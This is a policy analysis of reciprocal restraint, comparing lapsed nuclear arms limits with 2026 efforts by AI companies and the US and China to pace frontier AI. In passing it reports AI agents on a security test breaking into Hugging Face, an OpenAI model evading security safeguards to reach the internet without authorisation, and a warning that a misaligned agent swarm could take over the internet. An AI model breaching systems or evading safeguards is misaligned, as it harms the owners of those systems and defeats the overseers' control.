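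Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The six months passed without a new agreement. In August, Kommersant reported that Washington wanted a "better" deal that included China, that the two governments were not in talks, and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

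Russian officials blame the United States. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative to the UN in Geneva, said that Washington had ignored Moscow's proposals and wanted a free hand. According to the Russian state news site Vesti (2026), he acknowledged that the Americans were not yet talking about directly increasing their number of warheads, but said they had confirmed they were ready to load stored warheads onto existing missiles and convert some aircraft back to a nuclear role. Gatilov has an interest in blaming the United States, though Washington's wish to include China is a real difficulty for Russia's offer, because a limit on only the United States and Russia becomes less attractive to Washington as China builds up its forces.

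Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that in November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization issued a declaration regretting that nobody had put the offer into effect. Five days later, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, had said a new treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible. The Shenzhen summit three days after that did not restore the limits.

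In early December 2026 there was still no mutual promise to observe the old limits, and the year Putin had offered was due to end in February. The limits may still be holding in practice, as Stefanovich thought in March, but outsiders would struggle to confirm it. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases in 2020, and the two governments stopped exchanging the treaty's detailed data in 2023. A nuclear explosion ends a test moratorium on a particular day, but either country could end this restraint by fitting extra warheads inside missiles it already has, and the other might not know for some time.

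### Visibility, temptation and the duty to explain

| | Could a rival see a breach? | What was cheating worth? | Who had to explain anomalies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons after 1972 | Rarely, because the laboratories could pass as civilian | A secret weapon, though of limited use against the United States | Members had to consult each other, but nobody had a right to visit |
| Fissile material in 1964 | New reactors, probably; changes in uranium output, only roughly | Very little, because the material was surplus | Nobody |
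| New START limits since February 2026 | Missiles, submarines and bombers, yes; the warheads loaded on them, no | Little at first, because both arsenals are large | Nobody, since the treaty's inspections and consultations have ended |

Restraint can hold even when cheating is hard to detect if nobody has much reason to cheat, as in 1964, but that kind of restraint usually achieves little. Restraint on something valuable needs a way to expose cheating. The Soviet Union announced its return to large nuclear tests in 1961 because it could not have hidden them. It was able to hide its biological weapons, and kept doing so even while its leaders were making real cuts elsewhere.

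A duty to explain anomalies would have helped most at Sverdlovsk, where American intelligence had a strong suspicion within a year but no way to test it. The dispute over Russia's tactical nuclear weapons also lacks a way to test suspicions. A government can provide one without a treaty by promising, when it announces its restraint, to answer questions about suspicious events within a fixed time and to admit outside specialists. The specialists are essential because Gorbachev repeatedly gave false answers to questions about biological weapons.

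## What restraint on frontier AI has been offered so far, and who has matched it?

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside specialists work inside the company and check how it builds its models, and OpenAI said it would do the same. This is the clearest case so far of one AI developer making a commitment and a rival agreeing to match it. But letting specialists in does not require either company to develop AI more slowly.

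Between January and 5 December 2026, only two companies seem to have delayed training a frontier model on safety grounds. OpenAI did so in September, after one of its models got around security controls, and Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November. Neither company presented its delay as a response to the other's.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made the best-known early promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI has kept competing with all its rivals. Outsiders cannot show that the promise's conditions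 have been met, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is.

Company safety frameworks also take rivals into account, but in different ways. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them. Anthropic's current policy contains commitments that apply only when competitors do the same. OpenAI's clause allows one company's weak safeguards to lead to weaker safeguards elsewhere, while Anthropic's commitments could lead to wider restraint, but only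 after another company has acted first.

### The staff letter and Amodei's first step

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. A day later, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement by then.

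The signatories gave up little by signing the letter. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. None of them promised to slow anything. The letter did show people in rival companies how many of their counterparts shared their worry, which is useful if the race is a stag hunt. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that no single lab could risk slowing down alone.

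Also in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei later warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

The incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The other was the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI. Amodei proposed three steps:

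1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They check its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
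3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, letting evaluators into the building, without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to make the rivals follow. Anthropic could not have carried out the second or third step alone. The first step also slows a company the least. The company gives up some secrecy and risks embarrassment, but its researchers can work as before. Amodei put evaluators first because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it.

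Altman replied the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". He called employee-like access for independent evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would provide it too. Manton Reece quotes the reply in a blog post also called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, responded favourably. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers depend on, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

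Altman's reply seems to have gone furthest because it named something OpenAI would do, while the others agreed with an opinion. By the end of November, Amodei (2026) had reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable report, so it is safer to count its answer as a promise than as a matching action.

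That autumn, Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. A limit on the pace of progress would need this sort of measurement, which nobody can make without inside access. Whether a foreign government would accept METR's word is a harder question, and part of the wider problem of detecting cheating.

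### The White House Accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a deliberately light, one-page document that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

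The accord is voluntary, as the administration wanted, so a signatory that ignored it would face embarrassment but no penalty. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the unveiling the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord does refer vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

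The accord comes closest to an industry-wide answer to Amodei's first step, since all six signatories endorsed outside evaluation. It did nothing to advance the second step. Huang signed despite having rejected pacing earlier that month, which is a good indication that signing did not commit anyone to slow down. It is also unclear how much access the evaluators would get. An auditor who reads documents the company selects could satisfy a loose reading of the text, but would be a poor substitute for one who can walk around and ask questions.

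### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced steps that do slow development. The most prominent was a delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training a new model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists most of the steps.

| Step | What Anthropic gives up | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining its next generation of models in January at the earliest, instead of November | At least six weeks | Evaluators inside the company; from outside, one use of a data centre looks much like another |
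| Hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses, improve | Sales from the launches it delays | Anyone |
| Wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable | Two weeks of faster research with each such model | People with access to internal records |
| Move more than 100 further technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens in earlier months | Some of its research effort, including several of its most senior capabilities leads | Evaluators and employees |

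None of these steps depends on what rivals do. Anthropic will use the extra weeks to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei insists the company acted proactively and not because of a security incident. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

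Anthropic did several things Osgood recommended. It announced a limited step, explained it as part of a wider policy and did not wait for a promise in return. In laboratory research, an unconditional message drew more cooperation than a conditional one. But Amodei addressed the request for reciprocation mainly to Congress. The essay largely outlines a law that would require frontier companies to assess risks before training or internal use, submit to testing by the government or licensed third parties, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also let the government block a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards.

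The law would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to build its successors, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of that. The gap is roughly what one would expect from the prisoner's dilemma, since a long wait puts a company at much less of a disadvantage when its competitors have to wait too. Congress and rivals can also use the gap to roughly judge how far Anthropic will go alone.

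Amodei has a theory of how rivals come to match a step without a law or an agreement, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. This kind of pressure could work well for embedded evaluators, which a competitor can adopt without falling behind. It is less likely to work for delays, because researchers and customers are also attracted to whoever has the best model.

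### OpenAI's answer on the same day

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay hours later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but they also believe it is imperative to continue building smarter AI. They proposed that the limits should change over time, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. This was consistent with Altman's comments in September that pacing did not mean stopping. Kanchwala reported those comments in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, along with Altman's support for independent auditors and shared standards.

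Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a standard statistic for how well a language model predicts text (lower is better). The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the essay as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a single number is easier to announce and match than a list of dangerous abilities. But a limit that keeps moving gives a rival nothing definite to match.

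*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the essay as a call for the labs to agree on these limits. OpenAI was thus proposing joint action, while Anthropic had begun alone and wanted a law to cover the other labs. OpenAI did not announce a waiting period or a new delay to match Anthropic's. Five days is too short to conclude that it won't, since Gorbachev took eight days to answer Bush, who had given him a much clearer list.

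OpenAI could reply that it had already shown restraint. According to Lotz, it delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model evaded security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The delay was real restraint and may have been as great a sacrifice as Anthropic's. But a company that stops to fix a fault is not inviting its rivals to stop too, and they learn little about what it would do when nothing has gone wrong.

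### Did development slow down?

New models kept coming through the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and the *Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Fable 5.2. At the old rate, the best score would have risen by two to three points in the 67 days between the releases of these two models, so progress at the frontier was about twice as fast as the trend. Two scores are limited evidence, but they are consistent with METR's estimate.

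These figures don't reflect the steps Anthropic announced on 30 November, which can only affect later models. The pause on general releases had already delayed some of its launches. Anthropic announced its delay three weeks after releasing a record-setting model, which invites the suspicion that Reagan had about the Soviet moratorium in 1985.

On 29 November, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind, by contrast, credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin points out in the article on Anthropic's delay. Hassabis had welcomed the idea of pacing in September, but there was no sign that Google had slowed self-improvement, the process Amodei most wanted to slow.

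Anthropic's new steps may not make much difference either. Lifland (2026) estimated their effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop.

| Step | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
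| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has postponed one training run but not its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods and improving existing models, and the eventual run will benefit from what they learn. The 14-day wait matters more because it would apply again with every important model. These estimates are very uncertain, and they depend on a model of a process that has hardly begun.

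Even a complete stop would gain less time than it seems to. A company progressing at twice last year's rate could stop all work for six weeks and be back on last year's trend six weeks after resuming.

So two companies have restrained some of their own development, by amounts that are small compared with the acceleration in the field.

### The case against trusting the companies

Karpf mainly objects to who is making the offer. In September Anthropic was ahead in the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. An industry-wide slowdown could help it keep its lead. American offers to stop nuclear testing and end the production of fissile material met the same suspicion, and both would have preserved an American lead.

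The November delay is a partial answer, because a company that wanted to freeze its lead would not slow down alone. It is less clear whether the delay was a sacrifice. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company's record stock market debut. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not think the delay would do much harm. By the standard of Kydd's model, it was probably too small a sacrifice to reveal much about Anthropic's intentions, though a longer delay might reveal more.

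Karpf also asks whether an industry should police itself at all. By November Amodei's answer was close to no, at least for the leading companies, since his outline would let the government block releases and internal training. Lifland expects many problems with that power but supports it because he thinks it is better than relying on companies to weigh the risks of their own products. They still disagree about the value of voluntary steps until such a law exists. Karpf can fairly object that companies chose and defined every step so far and can drop any of them. The reply is that Congress had not passed such a law, and a voluntary practice gives legislators something tested to copy.

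*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attacks the Race to the Top, arguing that Anthropic makes everyone race harder by trying to stay at the front to pull others towards better practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can also set an example from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes the second point as a reason not to lead. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not. The argument is hard to settle because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

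Lifland's group wants to go much further than pacing. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, the American lead might provide much of that time. If it takes many years, as Lifland believes, the United States cannot slow down enough by itself and needs a bargain with China.

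### Why the companies can't simply agree

Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to promise each other to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had good effects, and the Justice Department can prosecute the people responsible. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to postpone their next models, a customer could call that an agreement between sellers to withhold a better product.

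Safety is a weak legal defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not excuse an agreement by arguing that competition was harmful. European law is even more explicit, because the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The case also shows why the rule exists, since companies that are allowed to agree to slow development could slow their work on safety too.

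A company that decides alone to hold back does not break antitrust law, and a rival that sees this and independently does the same is generally safe too. Reciprocal unilateral restraint therefore carries less legal risk than a pact. Conditional offers can still create legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with financial analysts to invite its only competitor to end a price war. Valassis settled. An AI executive who publicly offers to delay a model if a named rival does the same could face a similar accusation. Anthropic's steps of 30 November carry less legal risk than OpenAI's call for agreed limits, because Anthropic asked its competitors for nothing in return.

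Companies have more freedom when they deal with the government. They can lobby together for a law, which is one reason to address a letter on pacing to Washington rather than to each other. They can also usually set common safety standards, as long as these aren't a pretext for restricting supply. Congress could exempt agreements on pacing from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but only for purposes connected with national defence. The administration could try to sponsor an agreement to slow down without a new law, though it was not an obvious sponsor because it had just praised its freedom from regulation.

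### What Washington and Beijing have said

The governments have offered less than the companies, and have clearly matched each other's restraint in only one case, which concerns nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States declared that a human would remain involved in every action critical to a presidential decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments, and American officials pressed China and Russia to follow. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account of the meeting also included this point.

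China matched the American declaration on human control of nuclear weapons about two years later. But neither government gave up anything it was known to want, since no leader is eager to let a machine decide whether to use them. Neither can inspect the other's command system to see how much its officers rely on AI advice. The statement also covers only one use of AI, so both countries remain free to build models as powerful as they like.

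In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The channel places no limits on AI, but it could later give each side a way to ask about suspicious events, which Washington lacked after Sverdlovsk. That would help only if each side used the channel to explain its own accidents, which neither has yet had to do in public.

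Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

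The three versions are compatible but promise different things, and only Bessent's is specific enough for either side to break. If the United States later accuses China of letting an AI system choose targets by itself, China can reply that it never agreed to prohibit this. Unwritten offers also caused trouble in the test-ban talks of 1962–63.

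## What could the United States and China hold back step by step, and why would either accept?

The unwritten promises from Shenzhen were too vague for either government to match. A useful offer would name an activity, a date and a length of time. Release dates are the easiest place to start, because anyone can see when a company releases a model. The use of AI to speed up AI research matters most for safety, but a rival can hardly see it.

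Neither government has shown much interest in slowing down. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that President Trump said on 14 September that the only guardrail the United States needs is a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering".

### What each side could give up

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that its opponents therefore attack things its supporters never wanted. Breaking pacing into separate restraints helps clarify what it would involve. The ratings below are rough judgements and assume that neither side lets inspectors in.

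| Restraint | Cost to the side that acts | Visibility to the rival | Ease of reversal | Can the other side give something equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the size of training runs | High, if the cap is low enough to matter | Low; training looks much like other uses of a data centre | A new run can start in days but takes months to finish | Yes, but a common cap restricts the side with more chips first |
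| Limit the use of AI to automate AI research | High | Very low | Immediate | Yes, though the side with better models gives up more |
| Delay releases | Moderate, mostly lost sales | Complete | Immediate | Yes |
| Keep model weights private | Low for the leading American companies, high for many Chinese ones | Complete | Easy before publication, impossible after | Not really; Washington would have to offer something else |
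| Slow the growth of large data centres | High | Good, from satellite images and power use | Slow, because construction takes months or years | Yes, but a joint freeze would preserve the American lead in chips |
| Rule out some military or cyber uses | Depends on the use | Poor | Immediate | Yes |

Model weights are the item on which the two countries differ most. Once a company publishes them, anyone can run the model and strip out its safeguards, and the company cannot take them back. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private, while several leading Chinese companies publish theirs. A Chinese promise to hold weights back would therefore be a sacrifice that American companies could not match in kind. GRIT allows the two sides to take different kinds of steps, as with the Soviet cuts to anti-aircraft missiles in 1991.

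AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests limiting automated research by restricting how long AI agents may work by themselves and forbidding them to start training runs. It would also limit post-training, the later stage that sharpens a model's skills, while allowing work on safety and narrow uses such as medicine. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research rather than block models once they reach dangerous abilities. A cap is easier to state and match, though the rival still has to see inside the company to check it.

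An extra problem with promises about cyberattacks is that one side could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a coordinated attack, as Xiao warns in *Beyond the AI Race*. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this easy to imagine. Each side would therefore need a quick way to ask the other what happened.

### An illustrative sequence

The following hypothetical sequence shows how Osgood's rules might apply. It assumes that the United States goes first, in 2027, and already has the legal power to bind its own companies.

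| Date | What Washington does | If Beijing matches | If Beijing does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Announces a general policy of slowing frontier AI, and the date of a first step that will go ahead regardless | No reply is due yet | Goes ahead |
| 1–30 April | Stops American companies releasing new frontier models, and invites China to take a step of its own choosing on frontier AI | China might hold back the weights of new models for 30 days; Washington then takes the larger step in June | Takes another small step in June, such as a month without publishing new model weights, and repeats the invitation |
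| June to August | Makes companies wait 30 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and lets outside specialists check | China adopts the same wait; Washington goes on to the September step | Lets the wait lapse at the end of August and returns to small steps |
| September to November | Forbids training runs above a published size, and suspends one restriction on chip sales | China applies the same ceiling, and both sides renew it every three months | Lifts the ceiling in December, restores the chip restriction, explains why and leaves the offer open |

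The April step is small and easy to see. Companies lose a month of launches, but their research continues, so the United States gives up very little of its lead. That makes the step safe but, by the logic of Kydd's model, a weak signal. The June step is a better signal because it slows research. Only a month separates the announcement from the pause, to limit the kind of rush that preceded the 1958 test moratorium.

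How long the United States should continue its restraint if China doesn't reciprocate depends on how much of its lead it can give up. If it can give up six weeks, it could repeat the April pause several times without a Chinese response. The June wait might set back its progress by up to a month, so it could risk only one of those without a response.

A Chinese company might use the April pause to win over American companies' customers. A limited response, as in the laboratory version of GRIT, would be to end the pause a week early. New chip sanctions would be disproportionate and contradict the policy announced in March. Washington would have to avoid new sanctions throughout the sequence, which would probably be harder for it than pausing releases.

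### How far behind is China?

In models, China is months behind the United States. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Amodei puts the American lead higher, at up to six to twelve months. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models may understate the gap.

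Percentages can understate the gap between the top American and Chinese models. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that puts the gap in overall performance at only 2.7%. But leading models often get similar scores on tests that have become too easy for them, so a 2.7% difference could still represent months of work.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects that under current or looser controls, the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 will be about six or seven times the total available to Chinese firms. After that, the ratio depends on American policy and on how quickly China can make its own chips.

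| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent computing power from American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

These are projections, and the range for 2030 is very wide. They help explain why a gap of a few months between the two countries' models may not reassure either side. If AI research becomes mostly automated, the country with several times as many chips can run several times as many artificial researchers.

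### Why the obvious bargain suits neither side

Any rule that treats the United States and China equally would leave China second. If both countries halved their pace of progress, China would stay the same distance behind but would need six months instead of three to reach today's American level, so the American lead would grow in time. A joint freeze on data centres would lock in the American advantage in chips. An unequal rule could let China catch up, but the United States would then lose its lead. If only the United States froze its data centres, with six times China's computing power, and China doubled its own every year, China would catch up in a little over two and a half years.

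Americans have said openly that they want to keep that lead. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that when Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. Amodei objects to a pause for the same reason.

How much the United States should fear losing a few weeks depends on whether AI that can build its own successors would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have more gradual effects, which Rhodium calls the fundamental question. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. These are good questions,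 but a government that cannot answer them will probably assume that a Chinese lead would be decisive.

The United States may also lose less of its lead by slowing down than it seems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones (distillation) and could also steal American models and methods. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. If American progress stopped for six weeks and Chinese progress fell to half speed as a result, the United States would lose three weeks of its lead instead of six. The actual loss depends on how much Chinese companies rely on copying, which outsiders can only guess.

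China's reluctance resembles the Soviet objection to ending production of nuclear material, which would have left Moscow permanently behind. Some in Beijing also see the Cold War as a warning. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation there in which the American writer brought up nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow, and the Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

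### Why Beijing doubts American offers

In his September essay, Amodei asked for both cooperation with China and tighter limits on its access to chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The technology policy observer Xiang Ligang said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but was openly trying to widen the American lead.

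This criticism is accurate. Supporters of tight controls argue that the United States can safely slow down only if China slows too, and that restricting China's chips is the way to ensure it does. Washington may see the slowdown and the chip controls as consistent, but to Beijing the slowdown looks like a way of making the controls permanent. In November the United States mixed threats and promises in the way Osgood had warned against. Days before Trump left to discuss AI with Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department stopped Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres.

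Chinese commentators also doubt that American companies will slow down. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were speeding up work on computing power and new models and preparing to sell shares. "No company will actually slow down," the telecom industry expert Ma Jihua told the newspaper. Anthropic's delay in November is some evidence against Ma's prediction.

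The delay did not immediately change minds in China. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) describes a forum in Hong Kong two days after Amodei announced the delay. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI development strategy, thought the pace should depend on evidence and market forces, not on a few company chiefs.

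These are public statements, several of them in a state newspaper, so they show the official line better than the range of private opinion. Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, is more open to working with the United States but thinks the lack of trust makes sweeping agreements unrealistic. Xiao recommends exchanges on how to test AI safety, joint exercises on system failures, and channels for discussing incidents. These steps could prepare for restraint in Osgood's sense by helping each side understand what the other was offering, but they are not restraint themselves because neither side would hold anything back.

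### Whose promise would it be?

The United States would probably have to pass a law binding its own companies before it could offer China a limit on AI. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September and said AI companies could regulate themselves. Voters may be more willing to accept limits. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

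Until there is such a law, American companies' behaviour can hurt Washington's credibility more easily than it can help. Stan notes that the commerce ministry treated Amodei's essay as though it were White House policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts saw Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. Beijing may therefore hold a company's demand for chip controls against the United States. But it has little reason to treat the same company's six-week delay as an American concession, because Washington could not stop a rival company from carrying on.

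China would also have to bind its companies, and any slowdown there would be hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* reports that in November Tencent delayed its next model and Alibaba predicted slower cloud growth until 2028. An analyst blamed the American restrictions. China could present a delay caused by a chip shortage as voluntary restraint, so Washington would have to ask for something beyond what the shortage had already caused.

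### Throttling trade to get a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written with Simon Goldstein, Salib (2026) assumes that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The trade that matters most for AI is in chips and rented computing power. China could keep or improve its access to both by joining a slowdown, but if it chose to race, it would have to do so with fewer chips.

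Rhodium's projections suggest that the threat is strong now but may weaken. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, strict controls would more than triple the gap in 2030, from 5:1 to 17:1. If production grows quickly, they would widen it only from 3:1 to 5:1. Washington therefore has a reason to bargain soon, while a Chinese government confident in its chip industry might prefer to wait.

The two countries have suspended restrictions in exchange before. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes a deal at a summit in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Washington suspended a rule extending its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its limits on exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics need. Each could see what the other had suspended and could quickly reinstate its own restriction. That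 is encouraging, but both were mostly withdrawing recent threats, and giving up progress in AI would be much harder.

The deal also shows that China can restrict trade. Rhodium expects fear of retaliation to stop the United States from committing fully to strict controls, which would weaken the threat. Washington has also eased controls without demanding restraint in return. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) criticized a deal on advanced chips for giving China access while getting little back, and said China did not want the chips. Chinese companies do seem to want them, although Beijing would like the companies to buy Chinese chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reported orders for more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips.

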